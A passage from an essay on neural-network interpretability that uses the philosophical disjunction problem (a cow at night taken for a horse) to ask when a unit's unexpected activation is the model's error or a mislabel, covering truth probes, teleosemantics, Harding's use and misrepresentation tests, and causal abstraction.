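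Transfer also failed on counting. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and another used lists of five cities. A probe trained on the two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, while a probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. The network therefore distinguishes true from false on the longer lists, but not along the same direction. (Longer lists also make longer sentences, which may account for some of the difference.)

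Poulis and colleagues summarise other recent studies that also find limits. In 2025, Patrick Haller and colleagues corrupted the statements given to truth probes and found that the probes were fragile, and Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred better across simple logical changes than to general question-answering data. In 2026, Zhuofan Ying and colleagues proposed that truth directions range from general to specific, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth. A direction that works only for statements about cities needs a narrower label than "truth", even if the network uses it correctly.

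If a truth probe follows common belief, the network's training could be the reason. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and a popular misconception may predict that text better than the truth does. Later training for correct answers favors the truth. A probe trained only on uncontroversial facts can't show whether a model has learned to represent truth or common belief, because the two always match on those facts.

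## Whether an unexpected activation is the model's mistake or the label's

The doubt about truth probes and popular misconceptions arises for every kind of unit. When a unit activates on something outside its label, researchers can conclude either that the network made a mistake or that the label is wrong. Philosophers of mind have debated this choice since the 1980s as the disjunction problem.

### A cow at night

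In the usual example, which goes back to Jerry Fodor, someone looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. The brain state she normally has when she sees a horse is active. Most people would say that the state represents horses and is wrong on this occasion. But cows at night activate it too, so one could also say that it represents "horse or cow at night", in which case it is right.

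*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, argues that correlation can't determine whether the model or the label is wrong. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 photographs, 950 of horses and 50 of cows at night. The label "horse" has a specificity of 0.95, while "horse or cow at night" has a specificity of 1.0. Anyone who chose labels purely by fit would keep adding cases until the label listed everything that activates the unit. Specificity and sensitivity would then both be 1.0, and the unit could never be wrong. Mutual information has the same bias, because no property shares more information with the unit's activation than the property of activating it.

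A preference for short labels would stop the list from growing. But it would also favour "cat face" over "cat face or car front" for neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, and so treat every activation on a car front as a cat detector's mistake.

The 50 cows could therefore be errors or evidence that the unit is polysemantic. The unit could also be responding to a proxy, such as a large four-legged outline, which horses and badly lit cows share. As the dialogue points out, a researcher might find the unit that represents horses and still think it polysemantic, because the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses.

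Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't show whether the model or the label is wrong. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss a proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models develop similar arrangements of activations because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that this kind of similarity can't distinguish correct representation from error. Two networks that both treated cows at night as horses would match perfectly. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more chances for accidental similarity, and that many reported similarities disappeared once they corrected for this.

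### What normally causes the activation

One response is to ask what activates the unit under normal conditions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes several theories of this kind, including informational theories, which rely mainly on correlations in the system's current environment, and causal theories, which rely on what normally causes the state. If darkness is not a normal condition, the unit represents horses and its 50 responses to cows are errors.

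"Normal" is hard to define. Suppose it means common in the current environment, and someone connects the classifier to a farm camera that records ten cows at night for every horse. Cows would become the usual cause of the activation, so the unit's content would change even though no weight had changed. If "normal" instead refers to the conditions under which only horses activate the unit, the definition is circular, because it already assumes that the unit represents horses.

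The horse is also only one link in a chain of causes. It reflects light, the light reaches a camera, and the camera produces pixels. Landau and Keren describe the same problem for a person who sees a dog, where the chain includes reflected light and an image on the retina. In a classifier, the activation depends only on the pixels, so some pattern of pixels will always correlate with it at least as well as any animal does, and if the unit represented that pattern, its activation could never be a mistake.

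In a language model the chain is longer, because the model receives only text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that it can still lead back to horses, through the people who wrote the text. Most people have had no contact with enriched uranium either, but their thoughts can be about it because they heard of it from others. Language models also arrange colour words much as colours are arranged. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such a similarity can contribute to content only in combination with causes and history, because it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

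### What training selected the unit to do

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its function, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but the noise is a by-product, because our ancestors' hearts helped them survive by pumping. A heart that stops still has its function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating horses and fail at it when a cow triggers it. The dialogue applies this idea to networks, where the question is what training optimised a unit to respond to, which may differ from what it does respond to.

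Baker and colleagues note that people often see faces in electric outlets. Suppose outlets and faces produced the same response in the brain's face area. If we considered only the information the response carries, we would say the area represents "faces or face-like objects". But if the area's function is to help identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error.

This makes content depend on training history. Engineers could train one network to find horses and another to find horses and any cow left out at night, and the two could end up with identical weights because the first never quite learned to exclude cows at night. When a cow at night activates the unit, only the first network has made an error. No experiment on the networks could tell them apart, so a researcher would need to see the training records.

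Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a more extreme case of this dependence. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a living person. The copy's brain states have no history, so on a strict evolutionary theory they represent nothing. The same would be true of a language model's states, since language models never evolved. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's more relaxed view that functions can also come from learning or design. On this view, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but can acquire it as he learns from success and failure.

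Proxies are a harder problem for these theories. Suppose every horse in the training photographs wore a saddle, the unit detects saddles, and later layers turn its activation into the output "horse". The activation helped lower the loss, and the training record is the same whether we attribute this to the horses or the saddles. Harding notes that some teleosemantic theories emphasise whatever produces a state, and others whatever consumes it. The earlier layers, which produce this activation, respond to saddles. The later layers, which consume it, give a correct output only if a horse is present. If the unit stays inactive on a horse without a saddle, it has made an error according to theories that emphasise the consumer, but not according to those that emphasise the producer.

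If the training data had included a horse without a saddle, the correct answer would still have been "horse", which favours that label. But with enough such pictures, the unit might never have become a saddle detector.

A unit can also do what training selected it for and still be active mostly when no horse is there. If training penalizes a missed horse ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the expected penalty is lowest when the unit responds whenever the chance of a horse exceeds 1 in 11. This raises the disjunction problem again, because the unit could represent "horse" and often be wrong, or represent "possible horse" and usually be right.

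Language models complicate this further because they undergo several kinds of training. The dialogue observes that a model that continues a flat-earther's essay with "the Earth is flat" has predicted the text well, so by that standard it has made no mistake. Later training on human ratings can set a different standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models trained this way are especially good candidates for having states that are about the world.

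SAE latents are also shaped by training, which rewards reconstructing activations sparsely. When absorption leaves the latent for words starting with L inactive on "lion", the SAE is doing what its training rewards, and the language model may still have processed the word correctly. SAE training also doesn't require any latent to detect reasoning, so when a candidate "reasoning" latent activates on advice about packing china, that is a reason to suspect the label before the model.

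### What later layers do with it

On use theories, a state's content depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. If a cow at night activates the unit, and the later layers raise the scores for "mane" and "stable" as they would for a horse, the network is treating the cow as a horse. This supports calling the activation an error. The dialogue describes a hypothetical network that removes noise from pictures. If it restores a noisy picture of a cow as a horse, the mistake is visible in the output.

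Chalmers connects the two main kinds of theory of content, based on information and on use, with the two main kinds of experiment. Researchers who look at what activates a unit rely on information, while those who change an activation and observe the effects rely on use. He reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several possible contents.

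Use can also look broader than it is when researchers test only one kind of prompt. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But Chalmers notes that the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed something narrower than a general belief about where the tower is.

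Sometimes the mistake lies in how later layers decode the activation. Baker and colleagues describe activity that differs between faces and face-like objects, but only a nonlinear decoder could fully use the difference. If the next stage can decode only linearly, it will misclassify some electrical outlets as faces, even though the activity contains the information needed to tell them apart. Retraining the later layers to decode nonlinearly could then correct the error without changing the unit.

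A commenter on the dialogue proposes a related test, under which taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. Someone who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong, but if they had thought brown fur and black and white patches were equally likely, their state may have meant "horse or cow at night".

This test needs many cases because a single surprise doesn't make a prediction bad. Suppose 95 of every 100 dark shapes of a certain kind are horses. A network that gives "horse" a probability of 95 per cent has an average loss of 0.29 bits on these shapes, the lowest possible if it can't tell them apart. A second network that gives "horse" 99.9 per cent also favours "horse" when the shape is a cow, but it is overconfident, and its average loss is 0.50 bits.

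The commenter prefers this test to teleosemantics because people can mistake a star for a comet, even though the difference didn't particularly matter in human evolution. This objection is weaker for neural networks, which can learn about stars and comets in training. The prediction test is also incomplete, because the prediction itself needs a content. A classifier's output is a number in a position that people have named "horse". If that position meant "horse or cow at night", the output would be correct for a cow at night. Language models are easier to check, since one can compare the predicted word with the word that came next.

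### Harding's tests for use and error

Harding turns these ideas into experiments. She applies her three criteria (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) to a pattern of activations, a property Z and a task. Training a successful probe is enough to establish the information criterion.

To test for use, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so Harding lets a set of probes stand in for them. The set contains every successful probe for Z that reads the activations in a way the later layers plausibly could. If those layers were linear, for example, all the probes would be linear too. The edit a has to make each of these probes g less certain about Z, which means raising the entropy of its answer:

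H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

It also has to leave the answers of the corresponding probes k for every other property almost unchanged:

KL(k(h) ‖ k(a(h))) ≈ 0

If a probe gives a word a 90 per cent chance of being a noun and a 10 per cent chance of being a verb, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An edit that makes the two equally likely raises it to 1 bit. If the model then does worse on the task, it was using the information about the word's part of speech.

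The test for misrepresentation moves the probes' answers towards the truth instead. If p is the correct answer, the edit must satisfy

KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(p ‖ g(h))

for every plausible probe for Z, and again leave other properties alone. The activation misrepresented Z if this edit improves the output.

In Harding's example, BERT rejected a sentence about waltzes, perhaps because it mistook the noun for a verb. Suppose the probes give "noun" a probability of only 0.1. Changing the activation to raise this to 0.8 reduces the divergence from the truth from 3.32 bits to 0.32. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the explanation passes the test; otherwise, this activation was not the source of the error.

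The use test could fail on the waltzes sentence even if BERT relies on parts of speech, because removing wrong information can improve the output. It makes more sense to test for use on inputs that the model gets right. The misrepresentation test can also count a correct but uncertain state as an error. If the probes already gave "noun" a probability of 0.8, raising it to 0.9 might still improve the output a little, but it would be odd to say that the activation had misrepresented the word. The probes' original answer therefore matters as well as the improvement.

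The tests can also classify the response to the cow, but the result depends on the chosen task, because the task defines success. If the task is to find horses, reducing the decoded probability of "horse" on the cow picture should improve the output, which supports calling the activation an error. If the task is to find horses and cows at night, the same edit should make the output worse.

### What the tests idealise

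No researcher can check every plausible probe, and Harding considers it an open question which probes are plausible. She suggests training several and treating them as a sample. If none of them captures the form in which later layers read the property, an edit based on them may leave the output unchanged even though the network uses the property.

Controlling for every other property is also impossible. Harding imagines that BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An edit then removes information about which nouns are singular, and BERT finds both verbs about equally likely. This could be because BERT used the number of the nouns, or because the edit also scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical structure, so that BERT no longer connects the verb with "man". Training more probes can reveal such side effects,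 but only for properties that someone has thought of. Harding also recommends keeping edits small and comparing them with random edits of the same size.

Amnesic probing, which removes the directions that linear probes rely on, only approximates her test. It misses nonlinear ways of reading a property, and it removes all the information that linear probes can detect, even though a small reduction would be enough. It can also remove information about other properties whose directions overlap with the removed ones. Such overlap is unavoidable if a layer stores more properties than it has dimensions.

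Many layers may lie between the edited activation and the output, so other parts of the network can compensate for the edit, or an unusual activation can have strange effects. Harding suggests checking the result one layer at a time by converting each layer's output into word probabilities, as if it were the final layer's output.

Activation patching takes the new activation from a real input. To test whether the unit misrepresents the cow at night, one could copy in the activation from a daylight picture of the same cow. But this assumes that the network represents the daylight cow correctly. Harding points out that patching shows what would happen if the component represented one input as it represents another, which may not be what would happen if it represented the first input correctly.

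### Whether error belongs among the criteria

*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions much like Harding's for information and use, but rejects the condition for misrepresentation. It compares a representation to a map of Toronto on which the highways are correct and everything else is wrong. A driver who uses only the highways will do as well with this map as with an accurate one. Another driver could hold a perfect map the wrong way round and reliably get lost. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy.

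The examples show that an inaccurate representation doesn't always cause failure, and that failure can have other causes. Inaccuracy can still explain some failures. If the first driver leaves the highway and gets lost, the errors on the map are the obvious explanation. We can look for such cases with Harding's test, which checks whether correcting the state would improve the result.

The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help to explain a driver's journeys between any two points in the city. This is a fair criticism of a general theory, but dropping the task makes the problem of the cow at night harder. A unit that carries information about horses and reliably guides the network's response to them meets the paper's conditions for representing horses. But the unit also carries information about "horse or cow at night"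 and guides the network's response to both in the same way, so it seems to meet the conditions for representing that disjunction too.

Chalmers suggests a different role for the third criterion. He treats information and use as principles that determine what a state represents, and the possibility of error as a requirement that any good theory of representation should meet. This approach seems better. Researchers can label a unit without first finding an error in its activations, but a method under which no activation could be an error can't explain a network's failures as misrepresentations.

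### Content from a place in an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, approach content through the algorithm that a network carries out. In their example, a child or a network sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being both matched or both mismatched. A simple algorithm for this uses two intermediate variables:

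B₁ = 1 if the shapes are the same, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if the faces have the same expression, otherwise 0

answer = yes if B₁ = B₂, otherwise no

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if one can translate the network's activations into these variables in a way that also predicts the effects of interventions. Changing B₂ from 1 to 0 reverses the algorithm's answer, so changing the corresponding part of the network must reverse the network's answer too. Geiger and colleagues report that, for a network trained on a task of this kind, no grouping of individual neurons worked, but rotating the axes of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the structure.

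The part of the network that corresponds to B₂ then represents whether the two faces have the same expression. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and the output already have contents, so their account covers only the parts of the network between them.

Suppose one mismatched pair of faces puts the network into its usual state for matching faces, and the network gives the wrong answer. If B₂ means "same expression", the network has misrepresented the pair, but an algorithm in which B₂ means "same expression, or this particular pair" describes the network without exceptions. Geiger and colleagues conclude that error in such intermediate states seems to require a reason to prefer a less accurate algorithm. One reason might be that the simpler algorithm predicts more, and another that the larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it.

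The translation also needs limits. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues. It shows that, under mild assumptions about a network's size and layers, any algorithm for a task maps onto any network that performs the task if any translation is allowed. Causal role would then give a network far too many contents. Geiger and colleagues accept such mappings as implementations in a minimal sense, but think a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. If a child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the simple algorithm predicts that she will succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, B₂ represented at most sameness within some narrower domain.

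Researchers could test the cow at night in the same way. If the unit represents horses and poor visibility causes errors, the unit should also respond to donkeys at night and cows in fog, but not to a floodlit cow at night. If it represents "horse or cow at night", it should respond to the floodlit cow but not to the others. An outline detector would respond much like the horse unit to these pictures, but it should not respond to a horse with only its head showing over a stable door. Such tests can rule out a disjunction fitted to the known exceptions, but they can't by themselves make the remaining responses errors. A response is an error only by some standard, which must still come from training, the task or the later layers.

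### Properties that the network never had to separate

Sometimes researchers can't change the information about one candidate property without changing the information about another. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent, in which case no better experiment could settle the question.

Correlation in the training data isn't enough to make two candidate contents inseparable. Harding notes that two correlated properties can have different vehicles, and that one vehicle can carry information about two unrelated properties. If a network has separate directions for horses and saddles, researchers can change one and leave the other alone, even if the two always appeared together in training. Candidates can also look inseparable only because the test is too narrow. In Othello-GPT, researchers had to compare moves to distinguish "black" from "mine",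 because edits on single moves could not separate them.

The case is harder when a network has a single direction for both horses and saddles. Researchers can measure its response to each with pictures of wild horses and of saddles on racks, and one response may be much larger. But if the responses are equal and later layers treat them alike, neither what activates the direction nor how the network uses it favours one label. The training record doesn't either, because the network never had to tell horses from saddles. "Horse or saddle" would describe the responses, but it would wrongly suggest that training had rewarded a response to each separately.

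The commenter on the dialogue would probably say there is nothing left to decide. The comment borrows an example with two invented kinds of object. Bleggs are usually blue, egg-shaped and furry, and rubes are usually red, cube-shaped and smooth. Someone who already knows every trait of a blue, furry cube learns nothing more about it by deciding whether it is a blegg or a rube. Likewise, once researchers know what activates a unit and what the activation does, choosing between "horse" and "saddle" doesn't help them predict anything more. The choice can still mislead people who see only the label, since they can't tell from "horse" that an empty saddle activates the unit just as strongly.

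Further training could make the unit's content definite. If engineers train the network on wild horses and empty saddles until the unit responds only to the horses, then its causes, its use and its new history all favour "horse". On Shea's view, such learning can give a state a content it lacked before. The new training would not show that the unit had represented horses all along, or turn its earlier responses to saddles into mistakes.
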